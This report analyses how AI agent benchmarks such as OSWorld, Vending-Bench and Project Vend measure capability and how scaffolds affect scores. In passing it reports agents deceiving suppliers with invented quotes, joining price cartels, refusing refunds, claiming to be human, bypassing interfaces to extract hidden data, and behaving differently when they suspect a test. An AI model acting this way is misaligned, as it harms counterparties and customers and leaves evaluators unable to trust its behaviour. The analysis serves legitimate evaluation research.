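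A model can rename 40 files with one line in a terminal, but doing it through a graphical interface might take more than a hundred clicks and keystrokes, and the model has to process a new screenshot after each one.

Using a screen also leads to errors that don't occur in a terminal. A model can choose the right button and miss it by a few pixels, a problem that *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) illustrates with an early smartphone agent. A model can also click too late. In one hotel-booking task, a pop-up keeps moving while the model thinks, so the click lands where the close button used to be. Some early scaffolds tried to make clicking easier. *Agent S* (2024) gave the model the screenshot and a text list of the elements on the screen, supplemented by text recognition.

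### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently, and can't correct mistakes, it completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. The table uses three values of n. Six is the median number of actions an OSWorld task needs, and 318 is the average number Claude Opus 4.7 took on tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor.

| Success per step | 6 steps | 50 steps | 318 steps |
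|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 98% | 89% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 94% | 61% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 73% |

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time looks competent on the median OSWorld task but rarely finishes a 50-step task. To have an even chance of finishing one, it needs an error rate of about 1.4% per step. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can complete with the same chance of success, so a modest improvement in clicking accuracy can look like a large gain in ability.

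Correcting mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. If an agent that gets 95% of steps right catches and repairs four out of five errors without making new ones, its success rate on a 50-step task rises from 8% to 61%, the same as that of a 99% agent. If the 99% agent also replaces 30 of the 50 clicks with a script, and writing the script counts as one step, its success rate rises from 61% to about 81%.

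### Scores on the original OSWorld

OSWorld scores rose from about 12% to 85% in a little over two years. The 2024 figures below come from systems-analysis.ru and LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*, the 2025 figure from *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, the next two from Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, and the June 2026 figures from R&D World (2026).

| When | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
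| April 2024 | Best agent at release | 12.2% |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots only | 14.9% |
| 2025 | Best systems | a little over 40% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% |

College students serving as human testers completed 72.4% of OSWorld's original tasks. XLANG Lab, OSWorld's maintainer, later collected about 300 reported problems and released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's review, that release changed most of the task instructions, and the team has since changed about another 10%. Where the old version made tasks impossible or needlessly hard, some of the apparent progress came from fixing the test.

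Epoch AI's reviewers classified every task and found serious errors in about 10%. Some errors make correct work fail. One task asks for a car rental from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but its grader also requires a noon pick-up. Other errors let poor work pass. A task about zooming out of a spreadsheet accepts any smaller size, even if the text is unreadable. With this many errors, 85% may be close to the highest score an agent can legitimately get.

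The scores also measure less skill with graphical interfaces than the name suggests. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. Part of the rise in scores could therefore have come from progress in coding. Many instructions are also ambiguous, so an agent that handles the software perfectly can still fail by misinterpreting a request such as "align the textbox".

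### Stronger models, interface training and scaffolds

Some small models built to operate interfaces outscore a much larger general model, which is evidence that interface training helps. Wizwand lists two of these specialised models, GUI-Owl-1.5 and EvoCUA, at 52.3% and 46.1%. Each has 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL-235B, a general model almost 30 times as large, scored 38.1%. The comparison doesn't hold the starting model fixed, so it can't be used to measure how many points the training added. But it shows that a model doesn't need to be large to do well at these tasks, which makes lack of relevant practice a more plausible explanation for the low scores of big general models.

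Wizwand also lists scores of 8.6% for GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting and 20.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, both hard to believe as measures of ability. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives 65.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller model of the same generation as Gemini 3 Pro. Whoever ran Gemini 3 Pro most likely used a setup that didn't suit it. An evaluator who had only that run would have underestimated the model by 40 points or more.

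Google had previously offered computer use only as a separate model. It later trained computer use directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the score rose 13 points to 78.4%. The rest of the model had changed too, so nobody outside Google can say how much of the gain came from the computer-use training.

Scaffold effects are easier to isolate. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) ran the same Claude models both with one action per turn and with a batch of actions before the next screenshot.

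| Model | Actions | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Turns per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Single | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $36 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $34 |

Batching roughly halved the number of turns. With it, Opus 4.8 completed about two more of the 108 tasks, and Opus 4.7 completed between four and five more. These gains are small and could be luck. Checking would be expensive, since one pass through the benchmark with Opus 4.8 costs nearly $8,000.

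The step limit had a much larger effect. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, Opus 4.7 with single actions completed 4.6% of tasks at 150 steps, 13% at 300 and 13.9% at 500. GPT-5.5 completed 13% at all three limits. An evaluator who tested only at 150 steps would have concluded that GPT-5.5 was almost three times as good, but the two models completed about the same number of tasks at the higher limits. GPT-5.5 averaged only 95 turns even when allowed 500. It may have done all it could by then, or it may stop too early, as Opus 4.6 did in Fulcrum's experiments with a hidden judge.

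A better scaffold can also add a few points on the original OSWorld. Backlist reposted a company's claim that its system scored 83.6% with Opus 4.7, about the same as Anthropic reports for Opus 4.8. If the claim is right, the company's engineering raised the score about as much as upgrading from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have.

### Writing code instead of clicking

Epoch AI reports that agents with tools for running code score considerably higher on the official OSWorld leaderboard than agents that can only click and type. The entries also differ in model and design, so the tools may not account for the whole gap. Some agents use code even when their scaffold gives them no tool for it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4, for example, install a spreadsheet library this way during a task.

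Agents also work outside the graphical interface in OSWorld 2.0. Across the models that Yuan and colleagues analysed, terminal commands made up 24.7% of actions, slightly less than mouse clicks at 27.4%. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, files and programming interfaces, while Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between these and the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) supplies shell commands as an official tool alongside the mouse and keyboard, so its scores measure something different from those of agents that only have the screen.

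Code isn't always better than the graphical interface. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 used the graphical interface and kept the row intact, but missed a manager's approval that arrived in a chat message. GPT-5.5 was faster and used a quarter as many output tokens, but by editing the file directly, it missed information that a person at the screen would have seen.

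Some shortcuts also make successes harder to interpret. Agents running GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 extracted hidden application data in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. An employer might welcome some of these shortcuts and be alarmed by others, but they provide little evidence of skill with a graphical interface.

### What OSWorld 2.0 added

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times the median for the original OSWorld. In a typical task, the agent files an expense claim. It reads a policy document, collects receipts from email, matches them with bank charges, finds an employee number in an old report and fills in a clumsy web form. New messages may arrive while it works, and a simulated user answers if the agent asks a question.

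The best agent in the paper, Opus 4.8 with maximum reasoning and batched actions, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Among the models compared by task length, the two strongest completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes.

Agents dropped constraints they had read earlier, overlooked new messages, guessed instead of asking and submitted work without checking it. These failures had replaced clicking as the main problem. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. In the calculation above, repairing mistakes was enough to lift a weak agent from 8% to 61%, so a better scaffold or better training would probably help here.

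The interface still causes some failures. Of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents, and 44% were hard. Yuan and colleagues attribute much of this to moving screens and to results that someone has to check by eye, such as an edited video. But only six of the 108 tasks involve a continuously changing screen, so moving screens can't explain most of the low score.

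### Why Astra's 72.6% is a different measurement

In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. It would be a mistake to read this as more than a tripling of 20.6%, because the two figures count different things. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, defines both measures. If task i earns a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, then

**partial score = 100 × (sum of all sᵢ) / N**

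**full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N**

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent that passed 20 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would get a partial score of 74% without completing any task. OpenAI's figure is a partial score, and the comparable result in the June paper is 54.8%.

OpenAI also used a later release of the benchmark, from August, and ran only the tasks that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* counts 82 of these. The subset seems to matter less than the scoring. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.6% in OpenAI's earlier report and 65.7% on the offline tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.6% in Anthropic's runs and 70.2% on the offline tasks. OpenAI attributes the offline run to the benchmark's authors. On the same subset, Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points.

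OpenAI gave no full-completion rate for Astra, but it probably completes roughly a third of the tasks, judging by other agents with similar partial scores. Steel.dev lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with a partial score of 66.9% and full completion of 32.0%, and an agent from Simular with 73.0% and 28.25%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 77.9% and 41.7%, though on modified tasks with modified grading.

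The best published rate is also uncertain. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists Opus 5 at maximum effort with batched actions twice, at 44.3% and 31.4%, without explaining the difference. Steel.dev identifies the lower figure as Snorkel's own independent run. Even the lower figure is about 50% higher than the June record, although the change of release may account for part of the rise. People still seem to be well ahead on long tasks across several kinds of device. Ellis reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* that there are significant gaps to human performance on a benchmark introduced in November 2026, which covers Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web.

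### How far computer use trailed software work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that time horizons, which measure ability by task length, were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and reasoning tasks. That puts computer use about two years behind, though its horizons were growing at a similar rate. METR didn't know whether a domain that started so far behind would catch up or stagnate.

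METR had only an overall score for each agent on OSWorld, so it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does in METR's software tasks. Under that assumption, with h for the horizon and t for the length of a task,

**odds of success ≈ (h / t)^0.87**

A score of 40% on OSWorld means odds of success of 0.67. If every task took a person the median two minutes, those odds would give a time horizon of about 1.25 minutes. METR's software tasks gave a horizon of around 100 minutes at the time.

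A model could show a gap that wide without being far less capable at using a screen. If an agent makes four times as many errors per step on screen tasks and needs ten times as many steps for the same work, the compounding formula makes its horizon 40 times shorter. METR mentions a report by OSWorld's developers that inaccurate clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined. But it also points out that agents on WebArena, another web benchmark, had short horizons even though they could read the page as text, which weakens this explanation.

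METR still says that horizons differ greatly between domains, but its comparison dates from 2025. The same formula gives a rough update. If every OSWorld 2.0 task is treated as 96 minutes long, a completion rate of 20.6% implies a horizon of about 20 minutes in June 2026. The two figures for Opus 5 imply roughly 40 and 75 minutes. Going from 1.25 minutes to 20 means the horizon doubled four times in a little over a year. That matches or slightly exceeds the pace METR had found for software, which was about one doubling every four months. Computer use may therefore have improved about as fast as software without closing much of its two-year lag, though the Opus 5 figures suggest it may be catching up somewhat.

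This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. OSWorld 2.0 also has messier tasks than METR's software suite, and Yuan and colleagues found that task length predicts an agent's success less well there than in software. Some of the remaining lag would probably persist even if the agent received the same messy work entirely as text.

### AI Village

AI Village lacks the controls needed for even these rough comparisons. Its agents work on live websites, whereas Yuan and colleagues hosted their own copies of 31 web services. Nobody can restart an AI Village agent from the same state to see whether it would fail again. If a site blocks an agent from creating an account, the failure is weak evidence about the model's ability. Models and goals also change over time, so it's unclear whether better results in a later period come from the model, the tools or an easier goal.

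Agency errors in AI Village were part of the original case for a large elicitation gap. OSWorld 2.0 found similar errors under controlled conditions, with agents losing track of constraints and submitting work without checking it, so AI Village's particular scaffold can't explain all of them. But the official OSWorld 2.0 setup is also fairly plain, and similar errors would be expected if both setups gave agents too little help with memory and checking.

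One sceptic in the 2025 discussion doubted that the best scaffold available three years later would help AI Village more than waiting six months for a better model. Results on OSWorld 2.0 so far tend to support the sceptic. Batching added about two points to Opus 4.8's completion rate, while moving to Opus 5 added at least 11. But batching is a small change, and no office agent's scaffold has yet received the years of work that have gone into coding products.

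### What the early scores missed

Models' 2024 deficit on short desktop tasks has almost disappeared. The best models now exceed the original human score and are probably close to the highest score that the benchmark's faulty tasks allow. Better general models, interface training, coding shortcuts and repairs to the benchmark all contributed, but no published experiment measures how much each did. The performance of small specialised models makes it likely that interface training accounts for a substantial part of the improvement.

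The original 12% score fairly described agents as people could use them at the time. It was probably somewhat below what the models could have done with prompts and tools alone, since clicking errors were common and scaffolds such as *Agent S* had only begun to address them. If E, the set of allowed setups, includes training on the scale that developers later undertook, the gap was probably large. Its size is unknown because nobody has retrained a 2024 model with the interface data of 2026.

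The early scores were a poor guide to how long screens would hold agents back, as became clear within two years. The low completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 deserve similar caution as forecasts, especially since agents make so little effort to repair their mistakes. But they are stronger evidence of a present limit than the 2024 scores were, because the models tested had considerable interface training and still failed to keep track of the work.

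## Do simulated businesses understate models?

In simulated businesses, the agent works through emails and written orders, so it avoids the difficulties of using a screen. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tried to make the other parts of the work easy too. The two founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. Their agent orders snacks and drinks, keeps one vending machine stocked, sets prices and collects the cash, and the hard part is doing this for months of simulated time.

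The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and emails them. If the address belongs to a real wholesaler, GPT-4o writes a reply the next morning, using information about that company from the web. A subagent does the physical jobs of a human or robot, such as moving stock into the machine. A formula calculates what customers buy. GPT-4o gives each product a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which is how sharply sales fall as the price rises. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, season, weather and variety of products.

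The scaffold is a plain loop. Before each action, the model receives the last 30,000 tokens of its history, and it can store other information in a scratchpad, a table of named entries or a searchable database. Backlund and Petersson kept the design simple partly because a more elaborate one might favour certain models. They ran each model five times. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay its fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, including unsold stock.

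### Did full context windows cause the breakdowns?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with an average of $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476. In its shortest run, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, and the subagent found nothing to put in the machine. The model then declared the business closed and, when the $2 fee was still charged, tried to contact the FBI. In its best run, it tracked stock and average daily sales and identified weekends as busier, so it was able to run a vending machine and the failure was an agency error. Every model had runs that went wrong in a similar way.

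Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between these failures and the point at which the context window filled up, which they took as a sign that memory limits were not the cause. The result is evidence against the idea that agents collapse as soon as old messages start to disappear. But memory limits could still cause failures later, because the agent keeps working with a partial memory, and a forgotten delivery date may do no harm for weeks. Sonnet also wrote long daily summaries to its scratchpad and never read them back. Instructing it to consult the notes each morning would have been an easy way to check whether memory mattered.

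Another elicitation problem appeared when Andon Labs tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, through two online services. According to Aigazine, the model earned more through Moonshot's own service than through a third party's, and finished above the human baseline. Results on this benchmark vary so much between runs that luck may explain some of the difference.

### Balances on the second version

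In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the shop for a year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the terms of a deal. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go bankrupt and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs also added better tools for notes and reminders. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* gives the context limit as 69,000 tokens, with automatic trimming beyond that. Because the tools and the difficulty changed together, comparing the two versions of the benchmark doesn't reveal how much the better tools helped.

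The score is now the average bank balance at the end of the year, usually over five runs, and excludes unsold stock. This makes the old and new scores hard to compare. In the original test, Sonnet had put its money into stock in its most successful run, and a human player did about as well as Sonnet when only cash was counted.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
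| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 ± $1,367 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |

The Gemini figure is from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, and the others are from Andon Labs' leaderboard in September 2026. Opus 5 set a record in July, but its $245 lead over Opus 4.7 is well within the noise. Astra's lead is more substantial. Later in September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol, with $14,428, second to Astra.

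Andon Labs lists Opus 5's $11,182 on its leaderboard for agents that run the shop alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) instead describes a year of competitive operation, which would mean Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location. Agents in the Arena can make deals with rivals, including agreements to fix prices. TechFeed reports that Andon Labs recorded 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. An agent that runs the shop alone has no rivals, so price-fixing cannot have contributed to the $11,182.

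In the 2025 experiments, every model used its tools much less after about 120 days. The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, and they get good prices by bargaining or finding better suppliers. So the agency errors that once dominated the results are now much less common among the leading models, and commercial skill explains more of the differences between them. Most of this improvement came from newer models, which is evidence against the 2025 claim that such errors mainly reflected poor scaffolds. The claim that they reflected missing training could still be right, because developers may have trained the newer models on similar tasks.

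### Where the $63,000 estimate comes from

Andon Labs calculates that a good strategy would earn $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 in a year. The other 63 days presumably allow time to find suppliers and learn what sells. Epoch AI repeats the estimate and concludes that even the top models capture only a small fraction of "skilled-human performance". But the figure is a calculation by the company that built the simulation, and it does not record how any person performed.

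The only human result is from the original benchmark. One person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours, got through 67 simulated days and finished with a net worth of $844. A single short session is a weak baseline, and it does not show how a person would do over a full year with dishonest suppliers.

Astra's balance is about a quarter of $63,000. Andon Labs thinks that models fall short because they don't apply the analytical skills that the task requires. Some of the shortfall may also arise because a newcomer has to try different prices to learn how customers respond, and loses some sales while doing so. A skilled person might therefore also finish far below $63,000. Andon Labs could test this by paying several experienced shopkeepers to play the full year with the agents' tools.

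### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also had an agent run a real shop. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small one in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom under the name Claudius. It lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the second phase, says the likely cause of these failures was "a lack of scaffolding", meaning that the model was intelligent but did not have the tools to run a business.

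For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius software to track customers, suppliers and orders. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could browse supplier websites, set itself reminders and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic instructed it to check prices and delivery times before answering a product request. Anthropic also added two more agents, a manager called Seymour Cash and a designer of custom merchandise called Clothius.

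Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. However, Anthropic had also replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, the business had expanded to New York and London, and employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts. Any of these changes could have raised profits without better tools. Anthropic did not train a model specifically for shopkeeping, so the improvement is not evidence of what such training could add.

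Anthropic gives much of the credit to the compulsory checks. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The checks made its prices higher and its waiting times longer, but more realistic. The research tools also helped make these estimates realistic, and better prompts reduced unwise discounts. Clothius was useful too, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate job, which left Claudius free to sell food and drinks.

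After Cash arrived as manager, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash also approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each one cost the shop the whole sale instead of part of the margin. Cash and Claudius sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same model, so Cash tended to miss whatever Claudius missed.

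Project Vend therefore offers some support for the scaffolding explanation, mainly for procedures and prompts. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools would have been a much better test. Some weaknesses also remained after all the changes. Claudius and Cash nearly signed a contract that would have broken a US law against onion futures, and Claudius offered an employee a security job at less than California's minimum wage.

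Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training its models to be helpful. A model trained this way will grant a customer a discount even when the inventory system shows that the sale loses money. If a firmer prompt stops the discounts, the earlier losses reflected a propensity, and the model could already do better.

Real trade can also be harder than the simulation. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent their own businesses and try to make a profit with real money. Among the early listings, Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, and Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177. An agent with a new website has to attract customers, while a simulated vending machine has customers walking past it every day. A good balance on Vending-Bench may therefore overstate how well a model would do in an ordinary business.

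### Why did Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 earn less?

Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, earned much less than earlier Opus models. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) found none of the deception or power-seeking that Andon Labs had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although the model still joined some price cartels in the Arena. Opus 4.8's greater honesty may not be the reason it earned less.

Opus 4.8 could have avoided most of its mistakes without being dishonest. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left the machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document around 100 times per run and piled up overlapping notes.

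Bargaining results are harder to interpret because lies can bring prices down. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 won a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, when it had also ordered from their competitors. In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the false quote. On 5,000 cans a year (an invented but plausible number), saving 35 cents per can would add $1,750 to the balance, nearly as much as the $1,947 difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Nobody knows whether the supplier would have agreed to $1.00 if the agent had simply asked.

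Andon Labs came closest to a controlled test when it also ran Opus 4.8 with less reasoning. The model did much better at the "High" effort setting than at "Max", though still worse than Opus 4.7. At Max it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so it filled its context window sooner and compacted its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model forgot more as a result. If so, memory limits affect performance in this version of the benchmark, whatever caused the breakdowns in 2025.

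Token charges are another possible explanation. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* says the instructions also set a price of $100 per million output tokens. If the simulation deducts this charge from the agent's account, long reasoning lowers the balance even when it doesn't harm the agent's decisions. Running Opus 4.8 at Max with a larger context window would test the memory explanation, and adding the token charges back to the final balance would test the token-charge explanation. Under either explanation, an evaluator who assumed that the highest effort setting gives the best result would have underestimated the model.

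Fable 5's results are evidence against restraint as the main cause of such drops. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it did worse than Opus 4.7 at every effort setting and finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena, even though it had gone back to lying to suppliers about competing offers. In other business simulations, it formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 performed similarly at all effort settings, so too much reasoning doesn't explain its low score either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) originally listed maximum effort as the model's best setting on Vending-Bench and later corrected this to high effort.

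### Can a profit score separate skill from honesty?

Dishonest models' balances range from very low to nearly the highest on the leaderboard, and honest models' balances also vary widely. The table shows average balances from runs without competitors alongside Andon Labs' descriptions of how the models behaved.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
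| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods that it was never charged for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices when bargaining |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This keeps memory errors from counting as dishonesty, which matters for agents that lose most of their history several times a year.

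Astra's result shows that a model can reach the top without lying, but Astra might have earned still more by inventing quotes. Measuring the cost of honesty requires comparing runs of the same model. An evaluator could run Astra or Opus 5.5 once with the usual instructions, which say that only the final balance counts, and again with a rule against false statements. If Opus 5.5's balance fell by $2,000 under the rule, its lies would have been earning it roughly that much.

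Other measures would make the balance easier to interpret. Money lost to scams and days with an empty machine mostly reflect ability. Unpaid refunds reflect conduct, since sending a refund takes no special skill. The average wholesale price depends on both. A shop owner who wants a law-abiding agent should ignore any profit from unpaid refunds. A safety researcher estimating how much money a model could acquire should count that profit, and should also suspect that a well-behaved model's balance understates what it could earn under other instructions.

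Models may also have different reasons for behaving well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down collusion on ethical grounds, whereas Opus 4.8 worried that the simulation might penalise it. If Opus 4.8 avoids misconduct only when it expects a penalty, its behaviour and perhaps its profit could change when it no longer expects one.

### Models that suspect a test

Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". Knowing it was in a test would have increased its profit there. Its successor, Fable 5.2, seems to have lost money for a similar reason. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2 in November. It recognised the benchmark and remembered from the original paper that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales.

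Knowledge of the test usually inflates scores, and an agent that knows the demand formula could work out good prices faster. But Fable 5.2 also interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and customer complaints as exam questions. These suspicions were partly correct, since Andon Labs' public description mentions dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds. The model bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It is unclear whether suspicion caused the small orders. The earlier Fable 5.1 had earned only $5,422, so Fable 5.2 may have inherited its commercial weaknesses.

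The effect could be widespread. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Anthropic said little about how the model's behaviour changed, and the audit covered conduct rather than business skill. An evaluator could make Vending-Bench harder for the model to recognise by changing the company names, products and demand formula. A higher score on the disguised version would suggest that suspicion of being tested had lowered the model's score on the original.

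### The experiment that would separate the causes

Separating the effects of scaffolds and training would require testing one model in several scaffolds, with and without business training. Neither Project Vend nor the Vending-Bench leaderboard does this. Backlund and Petersson varied the configuration for a single model, but they used GPT-4o mini, which was too weak for us to infer much about current agents.

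The runs would be affordable. Testing three scaffolds with two versions of the model, with ten runs of each combination, would take 60 simulated years. At Andon Labs' reported cost per run, this would cost about $6,200 with GPT-6 Sol or $28,600 with Opus 5.5. Training would cost extra, and only the developer could properly train a closed model. Outsiders could use an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, which scored an average of $8,164 on the September leaderboard.

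The scaffolds should differ in ways that earlier results suggest matter. One could be the standard loop, another could add Project Vend's compulsory checks, and a third could have both those checks and a larger context window. Training should use other kinds of business, such as a bakery or a repair shop, with different demand formulas, so that the model can't simply learn the quirks of the vending simulation. All versions would need the same rule about lying to suppliers, because training that rewards profit could teach a model to lie, and the extra profit would look like business skill.

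## How can the gap be measured by experiment?

The shop experiment would compare three scaffolds chosen in advance, so it would not show whether another month of work would produce a better one. To find that out, an evaluator has to develop the scaffold in stages and record the score after each stage.

The evaluator holds constant the model version, the scoring program, the number of attempts at each task and the token budget for each attempt. The evaluator then splits the tasks into a development set, where engineers can read transcripts and try out improvements, and a test set that they never see. For a business benchmark, the two sets should contain different kinds of business, as in the shop experiment.

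The engineers log their hours and save a copy of the agent at agreed points. After they finish, the evaluator runs every saved copy on the test set and reports all the results, so nobody can pick a copy because it happened to do well on that set. Here is an invented example with 200 test tasks.

| Hours of work | Score on development tasks | Score on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 30% |
| 10 | 46% | 42% |
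| 40 | 58% | 48% |
| 160 | 71% | 50% |

The measured gap for 160 hours of work is 20 points, with a standard error of about 5. The gap in the development scores was 40 points, but half of that came from fitting the agent to particular tasks. The last 120 hours added 2 points on the test set, which could be luck. Scores may have levelled off because the model had reached its limit or because the engineers had run out of ideas, so METR recommends having another team try to improve the result.

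Engineers also differ in skill, so hours are an uneven measure of effort. A model can do the job instead. In *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 read transcripts from a GPT-5 mini agent on about 20 development tasks per domain, then rewrote the agent's instructions, tools and stored notes. The table compares the results on held-out tasks with the best of three human-designed methods.

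| Tasks | Best human-designed method | After automatic improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to Django, a web framework | 58.8% | 60.2% |
| Repairs to SymPy, a mathematics library | 61.8% | 63.6% |
| Problems using NumPy, a numerical library | 64.5% | 77.0% |
| AppWorld Challenge, errands in simulated apps | 36.2% | 40.3% |

The gains on software repair are tiny. The Django percentages correspond to 124 and 127 of the 211 tasks. An evaluator could apply the same method to coding and to running a business, spend equal amounts on each, and compare how much the scores rise. However, Opus 4.5 is a much stronger model than GPT-5 mini, and its notes may have given the agent knowledge that GPT-5 mini lacked. With GPT-5 mini as the optimiser, the method failed to beat the human-designed scaffolds in most domains. Either GPT-5 mini was worse at designing scaffolds or it had less knowledge to pass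 on.

### Sorting the failures

During development, engineers need to decide which failures are worth working on. METR's guidelines sort failures by how easily more elicitation could remove them. Besides the spurious and real failures described earlier, the guidelines include a category for tradeoffs, where an easy fix for one task could hurt performance on others.

| Failure | Example | During development | On the test set |
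|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits without checking, with plenty of tokens left | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, patch the run and continue, or count a success |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Look for a fix that works across tasks, or decide to patch it | Leave it, unless the evaluator decided to patch it |
| Real | The agent reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept | Make an honest attempt to fix it | Leave it |

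A bad habit counts as a spurious failure if an attentive non-expert could notice and correct it, and if it recurs in the same direction. For example, a shop agent that always assumes its orders have arrived has a bad habit, while one that misjudges delivery times in both directions probably lacks a skill. Hao and colleagues found a clear spurious failure in software repair, where agents often saved their changes in a way that left the submitted repair empty. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by more than 2%.

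Engineers can stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and the five most important causes of failure, and any failures that still appear are of new types. METR also wants an outsider to be able to read the transcripts and confirm that the evaluator classified every remaining failure correctly.

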